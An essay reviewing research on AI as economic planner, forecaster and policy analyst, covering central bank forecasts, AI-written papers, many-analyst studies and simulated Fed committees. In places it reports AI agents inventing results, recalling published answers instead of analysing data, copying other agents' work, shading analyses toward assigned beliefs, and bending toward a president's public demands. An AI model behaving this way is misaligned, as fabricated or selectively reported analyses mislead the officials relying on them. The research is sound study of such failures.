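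But the accounts show only what A spends, which may be more than it needs to. Suppose its manager could get the cost down to $5 with a month of hard work. If the planner pays whatever the accounts show, she gains nothing by trying. If it pays a fixed $8, the factory earns an extra $100 on every order of 100 units. The planner could replace her with an AI manager that doesn't mind hard work, and the problem would go away if that system shared the planner's aims and reported honestly. Parson doesn't assume this. He considers AI managers that put their own firm first, which would bargain with Max much as people would. Whether managers tell the truth then depends on their aims, and extra computing power doesn't change that.

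Fernández-Villaverde allows that an auction might get professors to tell the truth about teaching. But they would also try to mislead one another over many years, and he doubts that any scheme complicated enough to prevent this would work for problems much bigger than a department's timetable. He prefers a few simple rules: the first person to possess something owns it, people trade only if they want to, and they keep their agreements. He argues that these rules emerged from centuries of trial and error by merchants and judges, a process that resembles reinforcement learning.

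His argument about incentives is stronger than his argument from history. Roman law lasted for centuries, but that doesn't show its rules were good, because slavery, which it enforced, lasted for centuries too. Simple rules also do little for the downstream fishery if the run-off comes from 3,000 farms, because the fishery's owner can't negotiate with all of them. Pigovian Max and ordinary environmental taxes are both meant for such cases.

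### Sumner on what a superintelligence could add

All these arguments assume that the economy is hard to understand. In *The artificial macroeconomist* (2026), the American macroeconomist Scott Sumner questions this for macroeconomics, the study of inflation, employment and total output. He assumes that a superintelligent AI will one day do his job better than he does, and asks how much better. He argues that AI's advantage grows with the complexity of the problem, so he could draw every game of noughts and crosses against such a system but would lose every game of Go. He thinks macroeconomics is more like noughts and crosses. Its basic ideas, about shocks to total spending and shocks such as wars and pandemics, have changed little since David Hume in the eighteenth century, and Sumner can't imagine a plausible alternative.

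He also argues that large economies are easier to predict than small ones. If Iceland's fishing industry collapses, the whole country suffers, but a similar loss would barely affect the United States. Suppose an economy has four equal industries whose outputs each typically swing by 10 per cent, independently of one another. Total output then swings by about 5 per cent. With 100 such industries, it swings by only 1 per cent.

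This doesn't contradict Tabarrok, because a planner has to get each of the 100 industries right, and the total can be steady even when every industry fluctuates. It does conflict with Hayek, who thought totals are steady because people keep making adjustments, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. He specifically rejected the explanation that random changes cancel out. If he was right, an AI system could predict total output in a market economy very well and still do badly after replacing the people who made those adjustments.

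Sumner thinks a superintelligence could help central banks choose a better target and use more real-time data. He thinks the gains would be small if central banks adopted the policy he favours, which uses a futures market to help keep growth in total spending between about 3 and 5 per cent a year. He admits he can't be certain.

Sumner thinks other questions have no definite answer for any intelligence to find. One is how much a tax cut raises total spending. That depends on what the central bank does at the same time, and if it holds total spending steady, the answer is zero. Another is the true rate of inflation since 1959. The official index he uses has risen about eightfold, so $12,500 then should be worth as much as $100,000 now. But he isn't sure his daughter would choose even $100,000 in 1959 over the same sum today, since she would have no smartphone or poke bowl delivery.

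An AI planner would constantly have to judge how much different goods improve people's lives, for example when deciding whether a factory should make more phones or more cars. In a market, buyers decide that for themselves. More computing power could help the planner predict what people would buy, but it would not be enough to determine how much better off a smartphone has made them.

### Larger organisations run by fewer people

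AI could centralise an economy without any government deciding to plan it. Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* describes how this happens in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model. An organisation's headquarters needs local managers because they have knowledge it lacks. AI lets the headquarters obtain that knowledge without leaving the decisions to the managers, and makes it better at coordinating between places. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find that early evidence largely fits. They also discuss choices and conditions that could still favour decentralisation.

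None of this refutes Hayek, because a large firm still buys and sells at market prices and can lose customers to a rival. But if AI makes it efficient for five firms to do the work of 500, the remaining market will have fewer of the independent people whose separate judgements Hayek valued.

Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on mechanism design, the theory of how to get people to reveal what they know, for example through auctions like the one between the two factories. He is more worried about politics, and warned in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) that AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital political institutions.

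Myerson begins with a division between workers that became obvious during the pandemic. "Networkers" could work from home because they took in digital information, applied their knowledge and sent out more information, while "caretakers" had to be physically present. Nineteenth-century inventions helped networkers because motors replaced muscles and electric communication gave people more information to work with. Large organisations came to need many educated staff, and Myerson suggests that this growing middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI can do networkers' work, so it could reverse the trend and leave fewer people directing larger organisations.

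Myerson calls all current predictions of this kind, including his own, informed speculation. The link between office jobs and democracy is the least certain step, because many other things also helped democracy spread. The step from cheaper administration to larger organisations is better supported, since it matches what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict and have begun to observe.

His warning also changes what is at stake in the older debate. If Hayek and Fernández-Villaverde are right, anyone who tries to run a whole economy from the centre will run it badly, which gives even a selfish ruler some reason to leave people alone. Any advance in AI that weakened their arguments would weaken that reason too. Myerson suggests taxing AI to subsidise education, so that people still have a reason to develop their own intelligence. He also suggests strengthening the local foundations of political institutions,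 and thinks the countries that adopt AI first need to be the most cautious.

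## How reliable AI economic analysis is

The dispute over AI planners rests on theory because nobody has built one, but researchers can already test AI's economic analysis. In the memo example, the choice between AI and a staff economist depended on how often each makes errors of judgement. The evidence on these error rates differs for forecasts, estimates of a policy's effects and original ideas.

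### Forecasting

Since 2023 the Czech National Bank has compared an AI's forecasts of gross domestic product (GDP) with those of its economists. Both estimate the current quarter's growth before the official figure comes out, using the same data on the same day, including weekly figures such as electricity consumption and truck traffic. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the AI's average error was 0.22 percentage points and the economists' was 0.21.

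The machine is a random forest, which combines 1,000 simple forecasting models that each use a random part of the data. The technique is more than 20 years old and involves no LLM. The economists use all of the bank's models and add their own judgement. Those models probably include the random forest. If so, the comparison shows how much the other models and the economists' judgement add to it. The economists' forecasts were better by a hundredth of a point on average.

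The comparison covers at most 15 quarters, from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. A gap of 0.01 points in the average error adds up to 0.15 points over 15 quarters, so one quarter in which the machine's error was 0.15 points larger than the economists' would account for all of it. The gap is therefore not evidence that the economists are better.

The result is also weak evidence that the machine and the economists are equally accurate. If their errors typically differ by 0.1 points in any one quarter, with either sometimes the more accurate, the average difference over 15 quarters has a margin of error of about 0.05 points. The machine could therefore be anywhere from 0.06 points worse than the economists (nearly 30 per cent) to 0.04 points better (about 20 per cent).

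The comparison also began in fairly calm years. In its *Assessment of the fulfilment of the 2024 forecasts*, the bank reports that its forecast errors returned to normal in 2023 and were unusually small in 2024, after the large misses of 2020 to 2022. A random forest in its usual form predicts by averaging past outcomes, so it can't forecast a slump deeper than any in its records, even when an economist could see one coming because the government is about to close every restaurant. The model might have done much worse than the economists in 2020, when a good forecast would have been most useful.

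An older test by the bank, reported in *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB*, covers the difficult years. LLMs forecast inflation a year ahead from each quarter between early 2019 and late 2024, using only what was known at the time. OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate, with a typical error of 5.28 percentage points, compared with 5.48 for the bank's core model. That LLM is long out of date, and leakage may have improved its score, since its training data could have included the surge in inflation. But both errors are more than twice the bank's inflation target of 2 per cent. Accuracy depended much less on whether a person, a model or an LLM made the forecast than on whether the year was normal.

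More recent work at the bank suggests that AI can forecast well in ordinary conditions. Blaha (2026) forecasts Czech inflation with a quantile regression forest, the method the ECB uses, and gets better results than with conventional linear models. Officials can also see how much different data contributed to each forecast.

The bank's governor predicts that the machine alone will soon beat the economists, but for now "the judge remains human". On this evidence, a central bank could leave the routine estimate of current growth to a machine and lose very little, but it would still want someone with the authority to override the estimate in an unprecedented quarter.

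### Project APE and its AI judge

Nobody can check an estimate of a policy's effect against the true effect, so researchers compare AI-written papers with published ones. The largest such comparison is Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), run by the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich. APE had produced 912 papers by April 2026, far more than Furman's Paperwright.

An APE paper starts with a search for a natural experiment, such as a law that changed in some places and not in others. The LLM picks a question that the change could answer and decides what to compare. It then collects the data, runs the analysis and writes the paper, without human intervention.

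The papers then enter a tournament. Another LLM, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, reads two papers at a time and picks the better one based on how convincingly each isolates the effect and on its novelty, policy relevance, execution and scope. A rating system like the one used for chess players turns the results into a ranking. Every match updates a paper's estimated quality and margin of uncertainty.

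The tournament also includes 43 papers by people, from the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. As of April 2026, these human papers had won 82.9 per cent of their matches against AI papers, according to *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026). LLMs have improved a lot since then, so newer AI papers would probably do better.

Using an AI judge makes it practical to run thousands of matches, but it also limits what the results can show. LLM judges are known to be influenced by the order of the two texts and to prefer longer ones. A judge that reads only the papers also can't detect what they leave out. If a factory closed in one of the towns an analyst compares, and the paper doesn't mention it, the paper reads just as well as if the factory were still open. It may even read better than a competing paper that discloses a similar problem. The judge could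 also overrate the human papers, which it may recognise because economists often circulate drafts for years before publication.

The standard of comparison is also very high, because the 43 human papers come from journals that reject most submissions, while the AI side includes everything APE produced. Most papers by economists would lose to those 43 too. The tournament leaves out the memos that a ministry's own staff write in a week, which are the ministry's real alternative to an AI paper.

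### Ideas and execution

Li tried to find out why the AI papers lose by comparing the 912 AI papers with 41 of the human papers and scoring their ideas separately from their execution.

Two LLMs trained on thousands of past publication decisions judged the ideas from summaries of 120 to 150 words, which another LLM wrote from each paper's abstract and introduction. The summaries covered the subject, the gap in existing knowledge, the question, the way of isolating the effect and the claimed contribution, but not the results. The two LLMs estimated the chance that an idea was exceptional at 47.1 per cent on average for human papers and 16.5 per cent for AI papers. Gemini judged execution from the full papers, and gave the human ones an average of 4.38 out of 5 and the AI ones 3.84.

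Li compared the two gaps by dividing each by the typical spread of scores. The gap in ideas is 2.23 times the spread and the gap in execution is 0.90 times, so he attributes about 71 per cent of the difference in quality to ideas and 29 per cent to execution.

That split is less certain than it looks. One of the two LLMs gave AI ideas a 31 per cent chance of being exceptional and the other gave them 2 per cent, and Li notes that averaging the two makes the gap look larger than either does alone. Both LLMs were trained on journals' decisions, so their scores reflect what editors like, and editors had already chosen all the human papers. The execution scores come from the same kind of model that judges the tournament, so they would contain the same errors.

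The detailed scores are more useful. Li found no significant difference in robustness checks, which rerun an analysis with other reasonable choices. The widest gap in execution was in explaining why an effect occurs. An AI paper might find that a higher minimum wage reduced employment without establishing whether shops bought self-service tills or shortened their opening hours. This is a serious weakness if the government is considering a new kind of raise, because people may respond differently when policy changes (the Lucas critique).

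Only seven of the 912 AI papers, or 0.8 per cent, beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. If idea and execution scores were unrelated, about a quarter of the human papers would do so. APE's papers were far less original than those in the top journals. But one of the idea-scoring LLMs rated 88 per cent of the AI ideas as at least "strong", the level it associates with good specialist journals. A ministry usually has its own question, though it would still need the AI to find a convincing way to isolate the effect, which Li counts as part of the idea.

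### Same data, different answers

Even a well-executed paper gives only one of the answers its data could support. Many-analyst studies reveal the others by having many people or AI agents independently use the same data to answer the same question. In the best-known example, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

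Such studies used to be rare because they took so much work. One finance study, by Menkveld and colleagues (2024), needed 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of labour. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated its design with 150 Claude agents in about 25 hours for $1,558. The agents studied ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the American stock market and answered six questions, including how fast trading volume had grown.

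The agents disagreed widely about the annual growth of trading volume, with the middle half of their estimates spanning 10.7 percentage points. Nearly all of this spread came from whether they counted the shares traded or their value in dollars. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of estimates spanned no more than a quarter of a point. Neither choice was a mistake, because the question was ambiguous. An official who received only one of the reports would probably not have noticed the ambiguity.

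Reviews by other AI agents left the disagreement between the agents' analyses almost unchanged. Most of it disappeared when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but largely because they imitated those reports. In trial runs, before the researchers isolated the agents from one another, some found and copied others' work. If several AI analyses agree, a ministry should therefore check that they were produced independently.

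In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) show how much results can depend on small choices that a paper doesn't mention. They asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 published figures on immigration and support for the welfare state. With the original code, both agents matched the figures perfectly. With only a description of the methods, Claude Code got the direction and statistical significance right 69 per cent of the time and Codex 78 per cent, but they almost never got the exact numbers. The original article didn't explain, for example, how it had treated survey respondents who didn't report their income, so the agents had to guess. Different reasonable guesses changed the sample by up to 1,000 people.

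AI agents also make plain errors. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four LLMs on three datasets, including the one on red cards. An AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected a third of them. In early trials, some agents wrote confident reports with entirely invented results, and others recalled the published answer instead of analysing the data. Among runs with neutral instructions, the auditor rejected 5 per cent of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29 per cent of those by Qwen3 Coder.

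Those LLMs date from 2025, and the difference between them supports Furman's view that invented facts come mostly from weaker or badly used systems. But checking facts would not have settled how fast trading volume grew, because both answers were factually correct.

### Whether an analyst's beliefs change the result

Disagreement among analysts matters more when it matches their politics. In a 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Researchers who opposed immigration tended to find that it does, while those who favoured it tended to find the opposite.

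Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether AI agents would divide in the same way. They gave each agent a short statement of belief for or against immigration and told it to analyse the data rigorously, but did not tell it to reach a particular result. Each agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, seeing all the earlier results as it went, and then chose one of the 100 models as its final answer.

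Among the 42 human teams with a known view on immigration, the two camps' estimates differed on average by 0.028, so for each percentage-point rise in immigrants' share of the population, their estimates of the change in welfare support were 2.8 points apart. The two groups of AI agents differed by 0.020, or 72 per cent of the human gap. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with people's attitudes, the two groups of agents still differed by 0.008, so the agents' choices produced a difference even when the data contained no effect.

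According to the agents' records, the two groups had nearly identical results after the first round. They diverged as each followed up findings that fit its assigned belief, and diverged further when they picked their final answers. At one point, an agent from each side found that higher immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated this as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent adjusted for differences between countries that might be distorting it. The adjustment is reasonable, but the agent looked for a problem only when the result went against its assigned belief, as human researchers also do.

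A reader would have trouble spotting the bias in the finished work. Miao and colleagues ran 160 analyses on four subjects: immigration, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and weight. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of them. For 31 of a sample of 40 analyses, at least two of three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics agreed that there was no major error. The two sides passed the AI review at similar rates.

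Alizadeh and colleagues got a different result from the same immigration data. When they told agents that the researcher held anti-immigration views, the agents changed their methods, but their estimates and conclusions stayed about the same overall. Explicitly telling agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis had a much larger effect. Claude Code then declared the hypothesis supported in 90 per cent of its runs, up from 10 per cent, although its estimates had hardly changed. It had dropped the rule it used under neutral instructions to turn its estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six to be negative and significant.

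Bertran and colleagues found that telling AI agents a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference to how often they found support for it. But agents encouraged to search aggressively for support found it more often than those told the hypothesis was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset.

The most likely explanation for these differences is how much choice the agents had. Miao and colleagues required each agent to try 100 models and report one, which left a lot of room for a belief to influence which one it reported. Alizadeh and colleagues counted every model that an agent ran, an average of 53 for Claude Code and 18 for Codex, so an agent couldn't shift the estimates just by choosing which model to report. They also used newer LLMs, which may be less easily influenced. Nobody has yet run an experiment that would separate the two explanations.

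If the amount of choice is what matters, fixing the analysis in advance, as Paperwright does with its time-stamped plan, should help. But the plan doesn't constrain the people who use the system. A lobby group could run Paperwright 50 times, get 50 papers that each followed their own plan, and publish the one it liked best.

### Whether AI makes research more uniform

Some economists worry about the opposite problem, that AI agents will all analyse a question in the same way. Alizadeh and colleagues found little sign of this on the immigration question. Codex's methods were as varied as those of the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many models as Codex. No agent's model exactly matched a human team's.

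More models did not produce a wider range of answers, though. Of the human teams' estimates, 19 per cent were positive and statistically significant, meaning that immigration appeared to increase support for social policy. Under 4 per cent of Claude Code's estimates were, and most were too close to zero to be statistically significant in either direction. Gao and Xiao also found that their agents explored fewer approaches than human finance researchers had, and that each version of Claude tended to use different measures.

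APE's papers are even more uniform. Li found that 74 per cent of them use difference-in-differences, the method in the earlier example of two towns, compared with 24 per cent of the human papers. This is partly because APE searches for laws that changed in some places and not in others, which mostly turns up questions that suit the method.

These findings are compatible because the agents vary a great deal in small decisions, such as which years to include or which other influences to adjust for, but less in their broad approach. When they choose their own questions, they also tend to choose similar ones. A ministry that ran one LLM 100 times would therefore get a range of estimates, but the range would probably be too narrow, because people would try approaches that the LLM rarely uses. Using several LLMs and asking a few economists to suggest other methods would widen the range.

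### When every side can commission a study overnight

Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and $1.68 per analysis. At that price, anyone with a stake in a policy can afford to run analyses until one supports their position.

Suppose the government in the minimum wage example is again considering a raise of $1. Estimates from defensible analyses average 1,000 lost jobs, and about two-thirds fall between 400 and 1,600. When a study cost $100,000, the retailers' association and the trade union could each pay for one. If neither pressed its economists for a particular answer, each could expect an estimate of around 1,000.

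Now suppose the retailers and the union each run 100 analyses for $168 and publish the most favourable one. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the retailers can expect their published estimate to be a loss of about 2,500 jobs, and the union can expect a gain of about 500. Both studies use real data and standard methods, and both would probably pass a review. The minister then has two reports whose estimates differ by about 3,000 jobs, and neither contains a mistake that explains the difference.

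If she split the difference, she would get the right answer of 1,000, but only because both sides searched equally hard. If the union had run a single analysis and found a loss of 1,000, the midpoint would have been 1,750. Low-paid workers without a union might not submit a study at all.

Bertran and colleagues want anyone who publishes an AI analysis to also publish the prompts and a range of results from other reasonable choices. The prompts would show if an agent had been told to find support for a hypothesis, but the retailers could still run the same neutral prompt 100 times and publish it with the result they preferred.

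The ministry can deal with this by making its own estimate of the range. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that a reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. To estimate it, AI agents carry out many plausible analyses and record every result. In the example, the ministry could run 500 analyses for $840. About three would show a loss of 2,500 jobs or more, so the retailers' study would have an m-value of about 0.006. The more familiar p-value wouldn't show how rare such a result is among reasonable analyses, because it measures only how easily chance in the data could have produced the result under the chosen analysis.

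Miao and colleagues applied the measure to the human teams' work on immigration. Of the reported analyses, 13.5 per cent fell in the most extreme 5 per cent of the AI agents' range, and 1.8 per cent fell in the most extreme 1 per cent. The teams may have picked striking results, or the agents' range may have been too narrow, making ordinary human analyses look extreme.

Gao and Xiao take a more systematic approach to the same problem. One agent lists the analytical choices that researchers could reasonably have made in a published paper, and another removes the invalid ones before anyone sees a result. A third runs every remaining combination, and a fourth checks its work. They tried this on ten papers from a leading management journal, at a cost of tens of dollars each, and reproduced all of the original estimates. The direction of the effect usually held under other valid choices, but its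 statistical significance often did not. The share of valid analyses that preserved both direction and significance ranged from zero to 78 per cent. Five of the ten papers claimed a robustness that their own data did not support.

Somebody still has to decide which analyses are valid, and the retailers and the union will argue about that instead. But if the ministry settles the list of valid analyses first, they will have to argue in general terms, before they know which choices help them.

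An extreme estimate can also be the right one. If a factory closed in one of the towns and only three of 500 analyses took account of it, those three would look like outliers. When a study has a low m-value, the ministry should therefore ask what it did differently. The retailers' estimate may be better than the other 497 if they can point to the factory closure, but it probably isn't if they can point only to an unusual choice of years.

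The range of estimates will often show that the dispute doesn't affect the decision. At the earlier figures of $2,000 gained for each job kept and $24,000 lost for each job cut, a minister who counts each dollar lost with a job as three dollars should approve the raise if it costs fewer than about 2,700 jobs. Even the retailers' study puts the loss at 2,500, so she can approve it without working out which estimate is right. If she counted each of those dollars as five, the limit would be about 1,640 jobs, and roughly one in seven of the ministry's analyses would put the loss above it. She could then ask her economists which choices distinguish those analyses from the rest, and whether those choices are sound.

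## Whether an AI policymaker can be tested before it has power

In the minimum wage example, the minister still made the decision herself, so a bad estimate from an AI system could affect pay only by misleading her. Before letting the system make the decision, a government would want evidence that it decides well, which is harder to get than evidence that it forecasts well.

Economists can observe only what happens under the policy actually adopted, which makes an AI's untried choices hard to test, just as it makes a policy's effects hard to estimate. Suppose a central bank's committee sets its interest rate at 3.5 per cent when an AI system would have chosen 4, and a year later inflation is a percentage point above the target. Economists can compare the AI's forecast for a rate of 3.5 per cent with what happened, but they can't observe what a rate of 4 per cent would have done. Inflation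 might have come down with few jobs lost, or a large bank might have failed.

Researchers try to get around this by testing an AI on past events, comparing it with a real committee, and letting it run a simulated economy. A government could also give it power in stages and watch the results.

### Replaying the past

A backtest runs a system on past events as if their outcomes were not yet known. It might supply only the figures available in May 2005, then compare the system's answer with what happened next. This works for the Taylor rule, which is the same formula in any year. But an LLM's training data includes text about 2006. If the LLM draws on that text, its score partly measures memory, a problem called leakage.

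GPT-4o remembers past American statistics very well. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked the OpenAI model for them without giving it any data. For months before its training text ended in October 2023, it gave the unemployment rate with an average error of 0.03 percentage points. They then told it to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether growth in particular quarters was above 2.5 per cent. It was right 97.6 per cent of the time for quarters before the 2010 cutoff and 98 per cent for quarters after it, so the instruction made no difference. For quarters after its training text ended, it was right 40 per cent of the time, though there were only about five of those.

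Hiding names and dates doesn't reliably stop a model from recognizing a historical document. GPT-4o was given a company's statement to investors with every name, number, place and date removed, and still identified the firm (the furniture maker Ethan Allen), the quarter and the year. A central bank's minutes from the autumn of 2008 would probably be easier to identify.

*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found a subtler fault. When asked for either the first published GDP figures or the later revisions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 blended the two. Officials at the time had only the first figures.

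*Fake Date Tests*, by Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) of Russia's central bank, presents a way to detect whether a model's forecasts draw on later knowledge it was told to ignore. In one example, they give the model a few statistics from May 2005, including the Fed's interest rate of 3 per cent, and ask for the rate a year ahead. They tell it to use nothing else it knows from after May 2002. They then repeat the request with the same statistics but a date far in the future. A model that followed the instruction would give the same range of forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did. In the 2005 version, the Chinese model Kimi K2 correctly forecast 5 per cent for May 2006, but explained its forecast by the Fed's habits in the 1990s.

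That answer may reflect good judgement, or the model may have recalled the outcome and added an explanation. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that no instruction to the model can establish which. A right answer is consistent with both skill and recall, and a wrong one could be a genuine error or the model imitating someone who didn't know the outcome. Only a test on outcomes that are not yet known can distinguish skill from recall. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts were comparable to standard ones in backtests but "largely inaccurate and stale" in real time.

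One remedy is to train a model only on text from before the test period. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents a model trained on nothing written after 1999, which leaves more than two decades of history to test it on. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models with a different cutoff for each year. When the researchers asked one of them about Claude Code, a product released after its cutoff, it made up a wrong answer, which is a good sign that its training data did not include later text.

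Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date are less capable than ordinary ones. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained larger versions, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The best averaged 58 per cent on a set of common-sense and reading tests, ahead of earlier time-limited models but behind the 69 per cent of an ordinary Google model of the same size. The Google model is itself far smaller than any system that anyone would consider for setting interest rates. For now, a government can run a clean backtest only on a weak model, because the strong ones have been trained on text from after the period being tested.

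The other remedy is to wait for new data. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had four LLM agents estimate 16 American statistics every hour until the official figures came out. The agents could search the web, and over six months they were about as accurate overall as professional forecasters. When the researchers let an agent continue after a release, its estimates jumped to the official number, so the test had to stop before the figures were published.

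A backtest with no leakage can give good evidence about forecasting, but it can't fully test a policy, because the historical data don't change with the AI's choices. If an AI replays 2021 and decides to raise interest rates early, it will still see the 2022 inflation that followed from the Fed's decision to wait.

### Imitating the Federal Reserve

Comparing an AI's decisions with a committee's avoids the question of what would have happened otherwise. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) is perhaps the most developed attempt. It simulates the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), whose members vote on the Fed's interest rate, with twelve agents that all run on GPT-4o. A simulated meeting goes as follows:

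1. The program collects what the committee could have known on the day, including economic data and the Fed's last statement.
2. It gives each agent the profile of a real member, built from that person's biography, speeches and past views on rates.
3. Each agent privately recommends a rate and states how confident it is. Less confident agents change their minds more easily later.
4. The chair opens the meeting, and the agents discuss the economy without naming a rate, junior members first. In a second round they say which rate they favour.
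5. The chair proposes a rate and may revise it if enough members object. Then they vote. If a majority votes against the proposal, the median of the members' preferred rates applies instead.

The discussion reduces dissent but adds little accuracy. When Kazinnik and Sinclair skipped it and combined the private recommendations with a simple voting formula, the average error was slightly smaller.

An earlier version, *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025), simulated the July 2025 meeting. Its agents agreed unanimously on a rate of 4.42 per cent, which was within the range of 4.25 to 4.5 per cent that the real committee kept. A forecast of no change would also have been correct.

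Two real members, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, voted for a cut at that meeting. George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* (2026) credits the simulation with producing rare dissent too, but this happened only after the researchers added political pressure. They weakened the chair's authority, tilted his proposal towards lower rates, and made it easier to vote for a cut and harder to vote for a rise. They also shifted the views of members who might succeed him, putting Waller's chance of the job at 90 per cent and Bowman's at 10. The simulated Waller then dissented in 88 per cent of runs, and the average rate was 4.375 per cent, still within the Fed's range. His dissent follows fairly directly from these inputs, and the simulation largely missed Bowman's.

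The pressure experiment in the 2026 version is more useful for judging an AI policymaker. A president demands a rate of 2.625 per cent, one percentage point below the current rate. If only the chair is pressured, the chair proposes that rate, but nearly all the other members vote against it. The outcome is 3.80 per cent, compared with 3.81 without pressure. If the president makes the demand in public, the rate falls by about 0.1 percentage points, although the demand contains no economic news. A public demand for a higher rate raises it by about as much.

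Real officials may or may not give way like this. But these LLMs moved about a tenth of the way towards whatever a president demanded in public, which matters to anyone who wants to put LLMs in charge of interest rates. A simulation can expose this kind of fault before the system has any power.

### How good the Fed simulation's record is

George Washington University reported in June 2026 that the simulation had come within a quarter of a percentage point of the Fed's rate at 93 per cent of past meetings. In the July version of the paper, the figure is 94.5 per cent, or 206 of the 218 meetings since February 2000. But the Fed left the rate alone at 144 of those meetings and moved it by a quarter point at 48, so someone who forecast no change every time would have come within a quarter point at 192 meetings, or 88.1 per cent.

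The simulation leads by 14 meetings. It came close enough at 17 of the 26 meetings where the Fed moved by more than a quarter point, but lost three other meetings by moving when the Fed held. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked GPT-4o directly, it could state what the Fed had done at 97.2 per cent of all the meetings, so it may have remembered the large moves rather than worked them out from the data.

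They argue that the simulation doesn't rely on this memory, because nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings the model could recall. This suggests the model isn't simply copying the answers. But it recalls 97 per cent of meetings, so we would expect it to recall nine or ten of any ten, and it could still use what it knows indirectly.

Their better evidence is that the model's average error was about the same for meetings after its training text ended (0.091 percentage points) as for earlier ones (0.082). But there are only 22 later meetings, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that samples this small can't separate skill from memory. By the paper's own statistics, the true error on unseen meetings could be more than 50% higher than on the earlier ones.

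At those 22 meetings, the Fed cut rates by half a point once and by a quarter point five times, a total of 1.75 points. Simply forecasting no change each time would therefore have been wrong by 0.080 points on average.

| | Simulation | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Within a quarter point, all 218 meetings | 206 | 192 |
| Average error, all 218 meetings | 0.083 points | 0.126 points |
| Within a quarter point, 22 unseen meetings | 21 | 21 |
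| Average error, 22 unseen meetings | 0.091 points | 0.080 points |

The simulation has no lead on meetings that can't have been covered in the model's training data. This comparison is slightly unfair to the simulation, because it gives unrounded rates such as 4.42 per cent, which produce small errors even when it correctly predicts a hold. The period also contained only one large rate move, which made a no-change forecast hard to beat. Still, nearly all the evidence of the simulation's skill comes from years covered in the training data.

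Kazinnik and Sinclair now freeze a forecast in the week before each Fed meeting, which is the right way to test the system. Two forecasts they recorded on 10 April 2026 implied a rate cut in April and a rise in June, but the Fed held rates both times. Each forecast was off by only an eighth of a percentage point, so both would count as successes on the quarter-point measure. A corrected version of the system gets both meetings right, but only in hindsight. Sinclair describes the system as a simulator, not a forecaster.

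Even a perfect match with the Fed's decisions would not show that the simulation's decisions were good. In January 2022, with American inflation at 7 per cent, the simulation produced a rate of 0.42 per cent. The Fed kept its range at zero to 0.25 per cent and began raising rates in March. This meeting counts as one of the simulation's 12 failures, although many economists now think the Fed started too late.

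The result also depends on which people the AI imitates. Kazinnik and Sinclair gave three versions of the committee the same data, with unemployment rising and inflation stuck above 3 per cent. With four past doves among the twelve members, the interest rate ended the year at 2.38 per cent, and with four past hawks it ended at 4.06 per cent. Both groups were modelled on real policymakers, but at least one led the committee to the wrong rate.

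### When success in a simulated economy carries over

Testing whether an AI could do better than a committee requires an economy that responds to the AI's decisions. Simulated economies, such as those in the AI Economist and the LLM Economist, respond in this way. George Washington University compares the simulated Fed to a flight simulator. Pilots can trust a flight simulator because engineers have checked it against real flights and because the air behaves the same whoever is flying. An economic test lacks this basis for trust, and shops and workers change their behavior when they learn that someone new is setting policy.

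This is the Lucas critique again, and it applies to simulated people as much as to statistics. Suppose a programmer builds simulated shops that behave as shops did in the past data from the self-service till example, where raises caused no job losses. If an AI policymaker promises to keep the wage in line with prices, the simulation will show no harm. If the simulated shops instead compare the cost of a till with the cost of a cashier, the same promise eliminates 3,000 jobs. More training in the first simulation would only make the AI better at setting policy for shops that don't behave like real ones.

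An LLM playing a shop owner might avoid the mistake because it can read the promise and do the calculation, while a real owner may not do the calculation or may not believe the promise. Horton's *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) raises the possibility that such agents act out theories and findings from their training text. If that text includes Kydland and Prescott, simulated workers may see through a central bank's broken promise sooner than real workers would, so the test would partly confirm what the textbooks already say. This doesn't worry Horton much, since a realistic enough model of human behaviour can be useful without proving anything about people. That is reasonable for exploring ideas, but a government needs stronger evidence before it lets an AI set its interest rate.

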